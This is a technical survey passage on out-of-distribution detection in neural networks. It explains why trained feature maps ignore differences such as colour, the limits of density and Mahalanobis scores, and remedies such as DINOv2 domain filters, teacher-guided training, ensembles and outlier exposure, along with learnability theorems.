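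The two images can be far apart. The result for the ball's surface also holds for the surface of the cube of all possible pictures, where the point opposite a picture is its photographic negative. Some picture must therefore have exactly the same features as its own negative. Training can influence which picture this is but can't prevent the match.

This doesn't contradict the bounds for residual blocks, which apply only while the data keep the same number of dimensions. The bounds don't hold at the stages where a ResNet shrinks the image, even with DDU's averaging.

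The lower bound arguably only needs to hold for inputs that actually occur, and the pair in the theorem may be two patterns of noise that no camera will ever record. If the shape pictures vary only in position (two numbers), size (one), rotation (one) and colour (three), they form a seven-dimensional surface within the space of all pictures. If that surface is smooth and bounded, then by a theorem of Whitney's, almost every linear map to 15 dimensions (twice seven plus one) sends different points on it to different outputs. A network with hundreds of features would have far more dimensions than this requires.

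The reply removes the impossibility, but the engineer still has to know which inputs will occur. The training pictures contain only red shapes and fill only a four-dimensional part of the surface. A map can keep all of them apart and still ignore colour. To make the lower bound cover blue shapes, the engineer must either know that colour may change or impose the constraint on the network as a whole, which brings back the problems of pixel distance. Far more inputs can occur if someone is building them to deceive the detector.

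### Networks that keep everything

An invertible network avoids the merging because it has as many outputs as inputs. Postels and colleagues cite a result by Behrmann and colleagues (2018) that a residual network is invertible if each block's $g$ multiplies distances by at most a factor below 1. Other invertible networks have no such limit. They lose no information before the last stage, but need much more memory and can be difficult to train.

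A network can preserve information in a form that barely affects a density score. Suppose an invertible network keeps outline and size unchanged but multiplies redness by 0.001. Dividing by 0.001 recovers the redness exactly. But a blue circle differs from a red circle of the same size by only 0.001, in a direction where the training features don't vary at all. If we again add 0.01 to each variance, this difference adds only 0.001²/0.01 = 0.0001 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. Similarly, in the recombined photographs described earlier, the network's unused outputs still contained the information missing from the logits.

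### Novel inputs with high likelihood

Generative models estimate the density of the inputs themselves, with no classifier to discard anything. Normalising flows do this with an invertible network $f$ that turns the data into a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. The density of an input is then

$$p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|,$$

where the determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. A low density might seem an obvious sign of novelty, but Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, cite several groups whose models, trained for example on CIFAR-10, failed to flag images of house numbers. Some models even gave novel images a higher density than familiar ones.

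This can happen without any error in the model. Suppose familiar inputs consist of 3,072 independent numbers, each from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel inputs have half that standard deviation. Apart from a constant, the log density under the familiar distribution is minus half the squared length of the input. It averages −1,536 for familiar inputs and −384 for novel ones, so the exact density is higher for practically every novel input than for the familiar ones. The density peaks at the centre, but in so many dimensions nearly all familiar inputs lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away from it.

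Nalisnick and colleagues therefore proposed testing whether an input's log density is close to the average for familiar data, rather than whether it is high. The test works in this example, since −384 is far from −1,536. It fails on novel inputs with an ordinary density, such as a point 55 units from the centre in a direction that matters to people.

A more accurate model can also be a worse detector. In the earlier one-dimensional example of Li and colleagues, with familiar inputs centred on 0 and novel ones on 2, scoring inputs by the exact density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of 0.855. If the engineer's model wrongly has a mean of −1, the AUROC rises to 0.919, but with a mean of 1 it falls to 0.5. Both wrong models fit the familiar data equally badly, so the engineer can't use their fit to choose between them. As the model's mean decreases without limit, the AUROC approaches its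 maximum while the fit becomes arbitrarily bad.

The group found a similar mismatch in real models. They trained normalising flows of different sizes on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. Flows that gave the faces a higher likelihood were not consistently better at detecting the CIFAR-10 images. A Diffusion Transformer, a more modern image generator, also failed to detect novel data when the group used its training loss as the score.

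### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that part of the problem would remain even with unlimited data and a perfect model. A picture shows the same object whether it is stored as pixel values, as a compressed file or in some other invertible code. They therefore propose that, under these ideal conditions, replacing one continuous invertible code with another should not change which inputs a detector flags. Density scores break this rule because density falls where a new code spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together.

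For example, let $x$ lie between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. The density is 1.8 at $x = 0.9$ and 0.2 at $x = 0.1$, so $x = 0.1$ looks more novel. If we store $z = x^2$ instead, the density is 1 everywhere and no point looks more novel than another. If we store $z = x^4$, the density becomes $1/(2x^2)$, which is 0.62 at $x = 0.9$ and 50 at $x = 0.1$. Now $x = 0.9$ looks more novel, even though each $z$ corresponds to exactly one $x$.

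The same is possible in any number of dimensions. If a distribution has positive density on a convex region, one can replace the first coordinate with its cumulative probability, the second with its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. This spreads the distribution evenly over a cube, where neither a density score nor the typicality test can distinguish any points. Le Lan and Dinh also construct codes that give each point almost any chosen density by altering a single coordinate.

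An engineer might object that nobody picks such codes and that pixels or learned features are a reasonable choice. Le Lan and Dinh would largely agree. They argue that the choice of coordinates reflects prior knowledge about what counts as unusual, and that engineers should state that knowledge instead of treating density as neutral.

Li and colleagues point to a quantity that does not depend on the coordinates, the ratio

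$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x)}.$$

A change of code multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. In the example above, if novel inputs are spread evenly over the values of $x$, the ratio is $1/(2x)$ in every code, and $x = 0.1$ is always the more suspicious point. But computing the ratio requires knowing how novel inputs are distributed. Ranking inputs by density alone gives the same order as the ratio if novel inputs are spread evenly over the chosen coordinates. When those coordinates are the shape sorter's features, blue shapes are not spread evenly, because their features are concentrated exactly where those of the red shapes are.

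## Adding features from other models, layers or data

Distance constraints and decoders try to make a single feature map keep more. An engineer can also leave the task network as it is and add a second feature map that responds to differences the first one ignores. A detector that reads both maps confuses two inputs only if each map gives them equal features. The pre-image of $x$ for the pair is therefore the intersection of the two separate pre-images:

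$$\{x^* : \phi_1(x^*) = \phi_1(x)\} \cap \{x^* : \phi_2(x^*) = \phi_2(x)\}.$$

Suppose the second map records only a picture's average colour. A detector that uses both this colour and the shape sorter's features can detect a blue circle and a red star as new. It will still miss a red circle with a fine crack if neither map responds to cracks.

### A filter for other domains

Yang and colleagues' method, domain filtering, adds features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a wide range of images. DINOv2's weights stay frozen. The engineer runs the training images through DINOv2, measures each image's distance to its 50th nearest neighbour, and sets a threshold that 99% of these distances stay below. A new input whose distance exceeds the threshold counts as novel. Any other input goes to a detector that uses the task network's features. Yang and colleagues prefer this to averaging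 the two scores because each score works poorly on the kind of novelty that the other detects well.

The table shows FPR@95 averaged over ten single-domain datasets. The group uses FPR@95 to mean the share of familiar inputs flagged. The unseen classes are those the group withheld from training.

| Features and score | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
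| ResNet-50, nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| The same with the filter | 64.3% | 2.5% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| The same with the filter | 60.0% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-50, ReAct | 71.9% | 47.7% |
| The same with the filter | 72.3% | 4.1% |

The filter removes most of the errors on images from other domains but has almost no effect on unseen classes. A satellite image of a river passes the filter because it is a satellite image, even if the task network was not trained on rivers. The ResNet-50's own detector then has to catch it, and it can't do so reliably without also flagging most ordinary images.

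The Mahalanobis version gained much less than the other two. On the colon images, the filter's features separated other domains from tissue almost perfectly, but FPR@95 was still 6.9% when the second step used Mahalanobis, compared with 0.2% when it used nearest neighbours. The filter flags the same images in both cases, so the difference probably comes from how the method combines the filter's result with the second score.

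A few unusual training images can also set the distance threshold too high. The Rock dataset, which the averages exclude, includes a picture of a marble countertop. Such outliers raised the threshold to about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue, and the filter with nearest neighbours had an FPR@95 of 52.5% on other domains. When the threshold covered 98% of the training images instead of 99%, the FPR@95 fell to 27.9%. The frozen features alone reached 6.6%, so they contained the necessary information and the high error came from the threshold.

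DINOv2's training data may have included images much like the "novel" ones. To address this, Yang and colleagues added chest X-rays, which they consider new to DINOv2. Its features separated the X-rays from colon tissue with an FPR@95 of 0.1%. The other test sets for colon tissue were digits, textures, scenes and everyday photographs. None contained colon tissue from another hospital, which would be a harder test and is more likely to come up in practice.

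### What fine-tuning does to pretrained features

An engineer who builds the classifier on frozen features and then fine-tunes it may lose much of their ability to detect other domains. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on each dataset's labels made it much worse at this, as the earlier comparison showed. But the labels also made the features more useful for telling classes apart, and the nearest-neighbour FPR@95 for unseen classes fell from 79.7% to 61.9%.

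The same trade-off occurs in language models. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) tested RoBERTa, which was pretrained on a large and varied collection of text, before and after fine-tuning it on labelled texts. The table gives FPR@95 for the Mahalanobis score, here in the usual sense of the share of novel texts accepted.

| Familiar texts | Novel texts | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned |
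|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Seven datasets of other kinds | 0–1.2% | 8.7–28.5% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| News items | Withheld news categories | 93.9% | 46.7% |

In plots of the features, the pretrained model put each domain in its own cluster. Fine-tuning split the familiar domain's cluster into one cluster per class, and novel texts landed between the classes they most resembled. As fine-tuning went on, classification accuracy rose but detection of other domains got worse, so Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early if both matter.

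Continuing RoBERTa's original training task on the new texts before fine-tuning did not preserve the pretrained model's advantage, and neither did adding a supervised contrastive loss. With film reviews as the familiar texts, these versions accepted 68.3% and 80.0% of the novel sentences as familiar, respectively.

The near-perfect results may be partly due to easy tests. Length alone is enough to tell a single sentence from a full review, and newsgroup posts have a distinctive layout. Flagging the film sentences as unfamiliar may also be unnecessary, since they have the same two labels as the reviews, positive and negative.

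Li and colleagues later found another fine-tuned language model that failed to flag most inputs from other datasets. They trained BART to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it was right 96.3% of the time on familiar pairs. Scores based on its outputs accepted as familiar over 95% of the pairs in SNLI, which poses the same task, and over 92% of those in QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers. Accepting SNLI pairs may do no harm, but the three labels don't fit QNLI. The test didn't include a frozen model, so it doesn't show how much of this failure fine-tuning caused.

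### Learning from a frozen teacher

A domain filter has to run DINOv2 on every new input. *Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes teacher-guided training, which uses DINOv2 only while the task network (the student) is learning.

The method starts with the teacher's features $u(x)$ for the training images. It computes their overall mean $\mu$ and the class means $\mu_c$, and puts the differences $\mu_c - \mu$ into the columns of a matrix $U$. The projection onto the directions that separate the classes is then

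$$P_{\text{cls}} = U\,(U^\top U + \epsilon I)^{-1}U^\top,$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the inverse stable. Subtracting this part leaves the teacher's residual,

$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x) - \mu),$$

which contains the variation that doesn't separate the classes, such as lighting or style. A small extra network $h$ tries to predict the residual from the student's features $\phi(x)$, and the student trains on

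$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \cos\big(h(\phi(x)),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\big].$$

The second term is small if the prediction points in the same direction as the residual, so minimizing it encourages the student to keep variation that isn't needed to predict the labels. After training, the engineer discards both the teacher and $h$. Any density score can then use the student's features.

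The table gives FPR@95 for ResNet-50, averaged over eight datasets, without and with the teacher.

| Score | Other domains | Unseen classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% → 13.9% | 70.1% → 59.1% |
| ViM | 26.4% → 15.7% | 70.1% → 60.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% → 22.7% | 70.3% → 68.4% |
| Highest softmax probability | 51.3% → 42.2% | 73.0% → 66.7% |

For other domains, the reductions are 11.61 points for Mahalanobis and 10.78 for ViM. The paper's abstract gives 12.87 points for nearest neighbours, but the averages in its results differ by 12.27. Classification accuracy mostly improved or stayed within 0.1 points, but it fell by 4.1 points on the yoga poses. The features also varied in more directions, with their effective rank on colon tissue rising from 5.2 to 12.1.

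A Mahalanobis score on the frozen teacher's features has an FPR@95 of 1.1% for other domains, so the student closed a little under half of the gap. The residual formula may explain why it didn't close more. Suppose the teacher's three features are outline, redness and brightness, and every training picture is red. A bright circle has the features (1, 1, 0.2) and a dim one (1, 1, −0.2), while the squares have (−1, 1, 0.2) and (−1, 1, −0.2). The mean is (0, 1, 0). Subtracting it removes redness, and the projection removes outline. The residuals are then (0, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0, −0.2), which differ only in brightness, so the student has to keep brightness but can still ignore colour.

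Any property that is constant in the training data drops out of the residual in this way. The improvement on other domains must therefore be a side effect, presumably because features that record brightness or style also respond to images from those domains. The loss does not guarantee that they will respond to a particular new domain.

The results for a DINOv2 student fit this explanation. With Mahalanobis, the extra loss only lowered FPR@95 for other domains from 22.3% to 21.5%, far above the teacher's 1.1%, even though the student started with the teacher's own features and the loss could have protected them during fine-tuning. *Beyond the Class Subspace* suggests that the teacher adds little when the student is so similar to it. It is also possible that the student kept the variation within the training images, as the loss requires, but lost its response to what those images have in common.

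### Features from earlier layers

The second feature map can also come from the task network itself. Its early layers may still respond to colour when the last layer no longer does, and using their outputs requires no retraining.

Choosing which layer to use is difficult. In *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025) use familiar data to measure two properties of each layer. They measure the share of total variance that lies within the classes, which falls towards zero in neural collapse, and how often the nearest class mean gives the correct label. Among the layers where the within-class share exceeds 0.2, they pick the one with the highest nearest-mean accuracy. They compress its output, because early layers produce very many numbers, and use the result to fit a new classifier and a density for detecting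 novel inputs.

The shape sorter's last layer would fail this test because its two features have a within-class variance of 2.5 out of a total of 27.5, a share of 0.09. The engineer would then check earlier layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, Jimenez and Katzfuss found layers that passed the cutoff and classified about as well as the last layer. Spectral normalisation delayed the collapse until the final layer.

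In a repeat of the Dirty-MNIST test with clothing as the novel inputs, adding the earlier layer's features raised the AUROC of feature density from 0.93 to 1.0 for VGG-16. A ResNet-18 reached 0.99 with or without them. Clothing looks nothing like digits, so this test is weak evidence about harder cases.

The selection rule also doesn't account for why a layer's features vary. If a layer encodes a shape's position but not its colour, the features of the red shapes still vary within each class. The layer can therefore pass the cutoff even though a blue circle would look familiar in its features.

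*Don't Collapse Your Features* describes a detector that joins 128 features from an earlier stage of the ResNet-18 to the 512 from the last stage. When both versions used CenterLoss, adding the earlier stage raised AUROC from 0.899 to 0.916 on house numbers and from 0.986 to 0.998 on noise. On the CIFAR-100 classes, AUROC barely changed, from 0.897 to 0.896.

Each figure comes from a single run, but the pattern is plausible because early layers respond mainly to texture and colour, which differ more between photographs and house numbers than between two sets of everyday photographs. Adding layers also adds directions unrelated to the novelty, which can dilute a Mahalanobis score, as the calculation with 99 uninformative directions showed.

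### Larger networks and more varied data

A network trained on more varied images should ignore fewer differences between inputs, because more of those differences matter for its training task. Consistent with this, the large pretrained transformers in the earlier comparisons detected novel inputs better than small networks did.

Li and colleagues examined twelve networks of different sizes and pretraining methods, with ImageNet as the familiar data. Using features from the largest, a DINOv2 network called ViT-G/14, the linear classifier fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. This shortfall shrank only slowly with network size.

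The scores that an engineer could use in practice did even worse. For every network, the best of six such scores, including Mahalanobis, energy and ViM, fell below the linear classifier. Using novel images to choose the feature directions for the Mahalanobis score closed much of this gap, as it had with the smaller networks.

### Training with outliers

Adding novel examples to the training data addresses the cause of the problem more directly, since it makes ignored differences matter to the loss. In outlier exposure, the network should give the correct label on familiar inputs and spread its probability evenly on outliers:

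$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x')\Big].$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outliers. If the engineer adds blue and green shapes as outliers, the shape sorter now has to detect colour, because its predictions must be confident for a red circle and uncertain for a blue one. But training on these outliers doesn't require it to detect cracks.

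Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with photographs from 597 other classes as outliers. The network became better at detecting new classes on most test sets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. It also became less accurate on ordinary test images, and its accuracy dropped by over 10% on images from known classes with an altered style or quality.

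That loss follows from the method. If an owner wanted blue circles sorted with the red ones, the network would now leave them unclassified. The engineer therefore has to decide in advance which differences should raise an alarm and which should leave the classification unchanged.

The outliers matter less in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, which keeps the feature map fixed and uses them only to train the small network that combines the scores. With noise as the only outliers, AUROC on house numbers was 0.922, compared with 0.916 when house-number outliers were used. These are again single runs, so the difference means little, but there is no sign that the house-number outliers helped, although the paper calls them crucial.

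### An "other" class

An engineer can also label the outliers "other", so that the network classifies each input as circle, square or "other". A star then has a correct label, which it wouldn't have with only two classes.

To test how well an "other" class covers classes absent from training, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines in CIFAR-100, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. They tested it on the remaining classes and estimated the similarity between classes from language-model representations. The network recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as "other", but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

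As in the earlier case of cats and dogs, the network can use fur to tell porcupines from keyboards, cups and skyscrapers, so it needs no features that separate porcupines from hamsters. Adding hamsters to the outliers would probably solve this case but leave the same problem with other furry animals. Li and colleagues consider an "other" class workable only if the engineer can choose examples that represent the inputs the system will receive.

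### Bayesian last layers

A Bayesian method keeps a distribution over a network's weights instead of a single setting, and is unsure about an input if plausible weights disagree about it. To save computation, engineers often do this only for the last layer. If the feature map is fixed and the last layer's weights $w$ have covariance $S$, the uncertainty of an output is

$$\operatorname{Var}\big[w^\top \phi(x)\big] = \phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x).$$

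The blue circle and its red twin have the same features and therefore the same uncertainty.

As with SNGP, the uncertainty shrinks everywhere as familiar data accumulate. In a linear regression on the shape sorter's features, for example, the first feature has an average square of 25 + 2 = 27, so with $n$ training pictures and a noise variance of 1, its weight has a variance of about $1/(27n)$. The output at the odd input (50, 0) then has a variance of $50^2/(27n) \approx 93/n$. This is 0.93 with 100 pictures and 0.0009 with 100,000, even though none of the pictures is near that input.

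Li and colleagues saw the same effect with a Bayesian last layer on the features of a ResNet-18 that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the distribution over the weights narrowed and detection worsened, approaching that of an ordinary last layer.

They extend the argument to all epistemic uncertainty, including that of ensembles. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, the distribution over the parameters collapses to a point, leaving no uncertainty for novel inputs. That is right for a last layer on fixed features, but doubtful for a whole network. In the one-feature example $z = a\,c + b\,r$, even a billion red shapes don't determine the weight $b$ on redness. Networks with different values of $b$ can fit all of them equally well and still give different outputs for a blue one. Experiments on ensembles can test whether this happens in practice.

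### Whether ensemble members ignore the same things

An ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starts. If their features omit different information about an input, one network may capture what another misses.

In the one-feature example, let $a = 5$, and let the output layer subtract the constant $b$ that it receives for every red picture. A blue circle then gets the output $5 - b$. If the random starts leave three members with $b$ = −3, 0 and 7, their outputs are 8, 5 and −2, and the third member classifies the circle as a square. If weight decay has brought $b$ close to zero in all three, each output is about 5 and the members agree. Leftovers from the random starting weights can differ between members, but weight decay, augmentation and the labels push all members in the same direction.

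*Out-of-Distribution Detection via Deep Multi-Comprehension Ensemble* (2024) argues that members are more alike than engineers assume. With the same data and training method, one can often align two members by reordering their weights or features, so that feature 17 of one network plays the part of feature 203 in another. The paper concludes that this similarity limits what an ensemble adds to detection. The standard formula for averages shows how strong the effect can be. If the errors of $N$ scores each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, their average has an error variance of

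$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

Averaging five members reduces the variance to 36% of its original value if $\rho = 0.2$, but only to 84% if $\rho = 0.8$. An invariance that all members share is worse than correlated noise, because it shifts every score in the same direction and adding members cannot average it out.

Other work is more favourable to ensembles. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) found that independently trained networks differ widely in how well they detect novel inputs, and that combining them improves detection substantially. In the DDU experiments, softmax entropy also worked better with five networks than with one. The 2023 paper's theoretical support is weaker. It proves that the gap in classification accuracy between familiar and shifted data is no larger for an ensemble than the average gap for its members, but this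 result does not cover detection. The proof also assumes that the members are independent, which is disputed.

An ensemble can improve detection even if its members don't disagree about novel inputs. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that disagreement, though commonly thought to reveal novelty, doesn't do so for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The paper explains the gain by treating each member, together with its score, as a detector that makes its own mistakes, some of which cancel when the scores are averaged. Consistent with this, averaging a score such as energy over the members worked even better than the usual ensemble.

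None of these results measures shared invariances directly. Two members can differ in detection performance because their scores weight the same information differently, and two members with similar features on training images may still respond differently to a new colour. The earlier evidence on whether networks share invariances is mixed. The same misleading background often caused errors in several of the ten CIFAR-10 networks of Şimşek and colleagues. But the metamers of Feather and colleagues, which one network treated like natural images, were often unrecognizable to other networks. Members that share an architecture and training data may be more alike than the networks Feather and colleagues compared.

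One could directly test whether an ensemble's members share an invariance by changing one property of ordinary test images, such as colour, and measuring how far each member's features move relative to their usual spread. If the features barely move in any member, the ensemble shares the invariance. If they move in some members, a density score for each member could reveal the change even when all members still predict the same label.

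## Can a trained feature map register what its training ignored?

The remedies so far either changed the task network's features or added features from elsewhere. A sceptic could argue that a detector built on task features must fail, for the following reason:

1. A density score depends on an input only through its features.
2. Training removes from the features every difference that the task does not reward.
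3. Some novel inputs differ from familiar ones only in differences of that kind.
4. Therefore these inputs get the same scores as familiar ones, and the detector accepts them just as often.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt has to concern the premises themselves.

Any detector's score depends only on the features if "features" means everything the detector uses, including other layers or a second network. The argument then applies to any information missing from all of these combined.

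Some novelty lies only in differences the network ignores, as with the blue circle, which differs from the red one only in color. But real inputs are often new in several ways at once. A tissue slide from another hospital may differ in stain, sharpness and magnification, and the detector can flag it if any one of these affects the features. If there are ten such differences and training removes each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, all ten disappear in only 11% of cases. However, training may remove related differences together, which makes losing all of them more likely. Dogs differ from cats in many ways, yet the Mahalanobis score of the network trained on cats, trucks and airplanes barely separated the two.

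The weakest premise is that training removes every difference between inputs that it doesn't reward. New inputs usually had more energy outside the class subspace than familiar ones, which suggests that training often leaves some of these differences in place. How much it removes depends on what it means for training to ignore a difference.

### Three meanings of "ignore"

Training may give no reward for keeping a difference but also no pressure to remove it, so the difference can survive in the features by accident. For example, a linear map from pixels to 100 features with random weights, each with mean 0 and variance 1/100, preserves squared distances on average, with a typical error of √(2/100) ≈ 14%. The red and blue circles, which are 14.1 apart in pixels, would usually have features between 12 and 16 apart. If training left this difference alone, the trained features would still register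 colour, although the task never required it.

Training may also penalise keeping the difference, as weight decay and colour augmentation do. But a penalty competes with the rest of the loss. Suppose a weight $b$ responds to both outlines and colour, and is best for finding outlines at $b = 1$. If training minimises

$$(b-1)^2 + \lambda b^2,$$

the result is $b = 1/(1+\lambda)$. Even a strong penalty with $\lambda = 9$ leaves a tenth of the original response to colour.

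*The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (2020) tests whether networks trained on pictures of clothing can detect novel inputs. Training included an explicit penalty on the information the networks kept about the input. Detection relied on the "rate", which is roughly how many bits an input's features take up compared with a reference distribution. Two of the three compressed networks reliably detected all four kinds of novel input: noise, handwritten digits, adversarial images and clothing turned upside down. The third did not, so using the rate alone does not guarantee detection.

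The upside-down clothing is the most relevant case, because all the training pictures were upright, so orientation couldn't help predict the class. But turning a shoe over also moves the outlines that the classifier uses, so the result doesn't prove that the feature map kept a purely irrelevant property despite the penalty.

Finally, the architecture may remove the difference. Suppose the first layer replaces every pixel with its brightness, 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. Pure red becomes 0.299, and so does the dark green (0, 0.509, 0). A circle in this green has the same features as a red one, whatever the later layers learn. Pure blue becomes 0.114, so this layer keeps red and blue distinct.

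The sceptic is certain to be right only if the network discards the difference between the two inputs completely, so that their features are identical. An architecture can guarantee this. Training can also achieve it, but someone would have to check. The Borsuk–Ulam argument shows that a map to fewer numbers must give some different inputs the same features, but not that a camera will record any of those inputs. If the network discards only part of the difference, the features still differ, but the score may not detect that.

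### A trace counts only if the score gives it weight

Suppose the shape sorter has a third feature that responds weakly to colour. Differences in lighting make its value vary among red shapes, with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a blue shape, the value is 0.2 away from usual, which is ten standard deviations.

If an average circle turns blue, the third feature adds 0.2²/0.02² = 100 to its squared Mahalanobis distance. The limit for three features is about 7.8, so the detector flags the circle. If the engineer adds 0.01 to every variance for numerical stability, the third feature adds only 0.04/0.0104 ≈ 3.8. The limit also falls to about 6, because the third feature now hardly affects the scores of familiar inputs, but the detector still doesn't flag the circle.

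A nearest-neighbour score based on plain distance does no better. If a shape is typically 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, the trace increases this distance only to √(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.54.

Rescaling the features to equal variance beforehand (whitening) doesn't help either. *Beyond the Class Subspace* points out that this is mathematically the same as using a Mahalanobis distance with one overall covariance. The paper explicitly leaves open the possibility that some score could recover the signal.

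Leaving out the constant would make some familiar images look new. In a network with 2,048 features, some directions barely vary in the training data, and their estimated variances are unreliable. Dividing by these variances would exaggerate tiny chance differences between familiar images.

### No score detects every kind of novelty

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021) that every score used to detect novel inputs fails on some kinds of novelty. The detector computes the score, a single number, from one input and uses it to decide whether the input came from the familiar distribution $P$ or from some other distribution. The result holds even if the detector has perfect knowledge of $P$, but it requires that the score not fully determine the input, at least for a set of score values that has positive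 probability under $P$. There are then distributions $Q \neq P$ on which the detector does no better than chance, because at every threshold it flags the same share of inputs from $Q$ as from $P$.

To prove this, Zhang and colleagues construct a $Q$ that gives the score the same distribution as $P$ does, but spreads the probability differently among inputs with equal scores. In the shape example, the second feature is symmetric around 0, and the Mahalanobis score depends only on its square. If a delivery contains only shapes with a positive second feature, such as larger than average ones, but is otherwise like the training data, its scores have exactly the same distribution as the training shapes' scores, so AUROC is 0.5. Using the second feature itself as the score would raise AUROC to 0.75, but that score would miss other changes.

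The theorem doesn't establish how likely such a $Q$ is in practice, and it applies to scores computed from raw pixels as well as from trained features. It also allows the undetectable $Q$ to be different for each score. Blue shapes are a worse case for the shape sorter, because no score that uses only its two original features can detect them.

The same paper shows that perfect detection is impossible if some novel inputs could also have come from the familiar distribution, which agrees with the total variation limit. If the two distributions don't overlap, the exact density of the familiar distribution is a perfect score, since it is zero for novel inputs and positive for familiar ones.

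Zhang and colleagues believe that house numbers have zero density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, because one wouldn't expect to draw a house number from it even with unlimited samples. They therefore blame estimation errors for the high densities that generative models give to house numbers. The earlier objection that density depends on the coordinates doesn't apply where the density is zero, since it stays zero under any smooth invertible change of coordinates. But a normalising flow with a Gaussian base gives every image a positive density, so the engineer still has to rely on its accuracy in regions without data.

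### When detection is learnable

Assumptions about the novel inputs can rule out some of these bad cases. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines which assumptions are enough for a method trained only on familiar inputs to learn to detect novel ones. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), adds results for AUROC.

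They consider a set of possible situations, each of which pairs a familiar distribution with a novel one. The method chooses its detector from a set $\mathcal{H}$ of functions that give each input a class label or the label "novel". Detection is learnable if there is one method $A$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n)$$

holds in every situation, where $S$ is a sample of $n$ familiar inputs with labels, $R$ is the average loss on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs, and $\epsilon(n)$ approaches zero as $n$ grows. The same $\epsilon(n)$ has to work everywhere.

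If all situations are possible, detection is not learnable for any $\mathcal{H}$ that contains at least two different ways to divide inputs into familiar and novel. Ruling out overlap between familiar and novel inputs is not enough either. Detection remains unlearnable if $\mathcal{H}$ meets three conditions:

- For every input, some detector in $\mathcal{H}$ calls it novel.
- The divisions into familiar and novel have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can divide in every possible way.
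- There is no finite limit on how many inputs a detector in $\mathcal{H}$ can accept as familiar.

A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, but it isn't enough here because the training data contain no novel examples. Similarly, for AUROC without overlap, detection is unlearnable if the comparisons between inputs have a finite VC dimension $d$, there are at least $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$ possible inputs, and for each input some available ranking puts it alone in last place.

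Fang and colleagues also found cases in which detection is learnable. If inputs are bounded and there are finitely many possible familiar distributions, the loss criterion above can be met if and only if a compatibility condition holds. The condition is that, for each familiar distribution and any tolerance, $\mathcal{H}$ contains a single detector that performs within that tolerance of the best possible, both on the familiar data and on every novel distribution that can occur with it.

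The shape sorter shows how a feature map can break this condition. If all the detectors in $\mathcal{H}$ use the sorter's two features, one detector can accept every red circle and another can reject every blue circle, but no single detector can do both, because the features of red and blue circles overlap even though the pictures themselves don't.

When familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. The theorem for a single training class also requires the hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ to contain every way of dividing the inputs into familiar and novel, except possibly the one in which every input is novel. The guarantee therefore has little practical value for photographs.

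### What a gap makes possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition by letting the required number of examples depend on the situation. They proved that detection can still be unlearnable when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is learnable if familiar and novel inputs are always more than some fixed distance $\tau$ apart. It is also learnable without a fixed gap if there is no overlap and either the familiar or the novel distributions have smooth densities with a known limit on how fast they change. In both cases, one sample size works for all situations if there is also a limit on how widely each familiar distribution can spread.

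When there is a gap, their method accepts exactly the points that cannot be novel given the training sample, which are those within $\tau$ of a training example. This makes it a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ and threshold $\tau$. It never accepts a novel input, and its false alarms become rarer as the sample grows.

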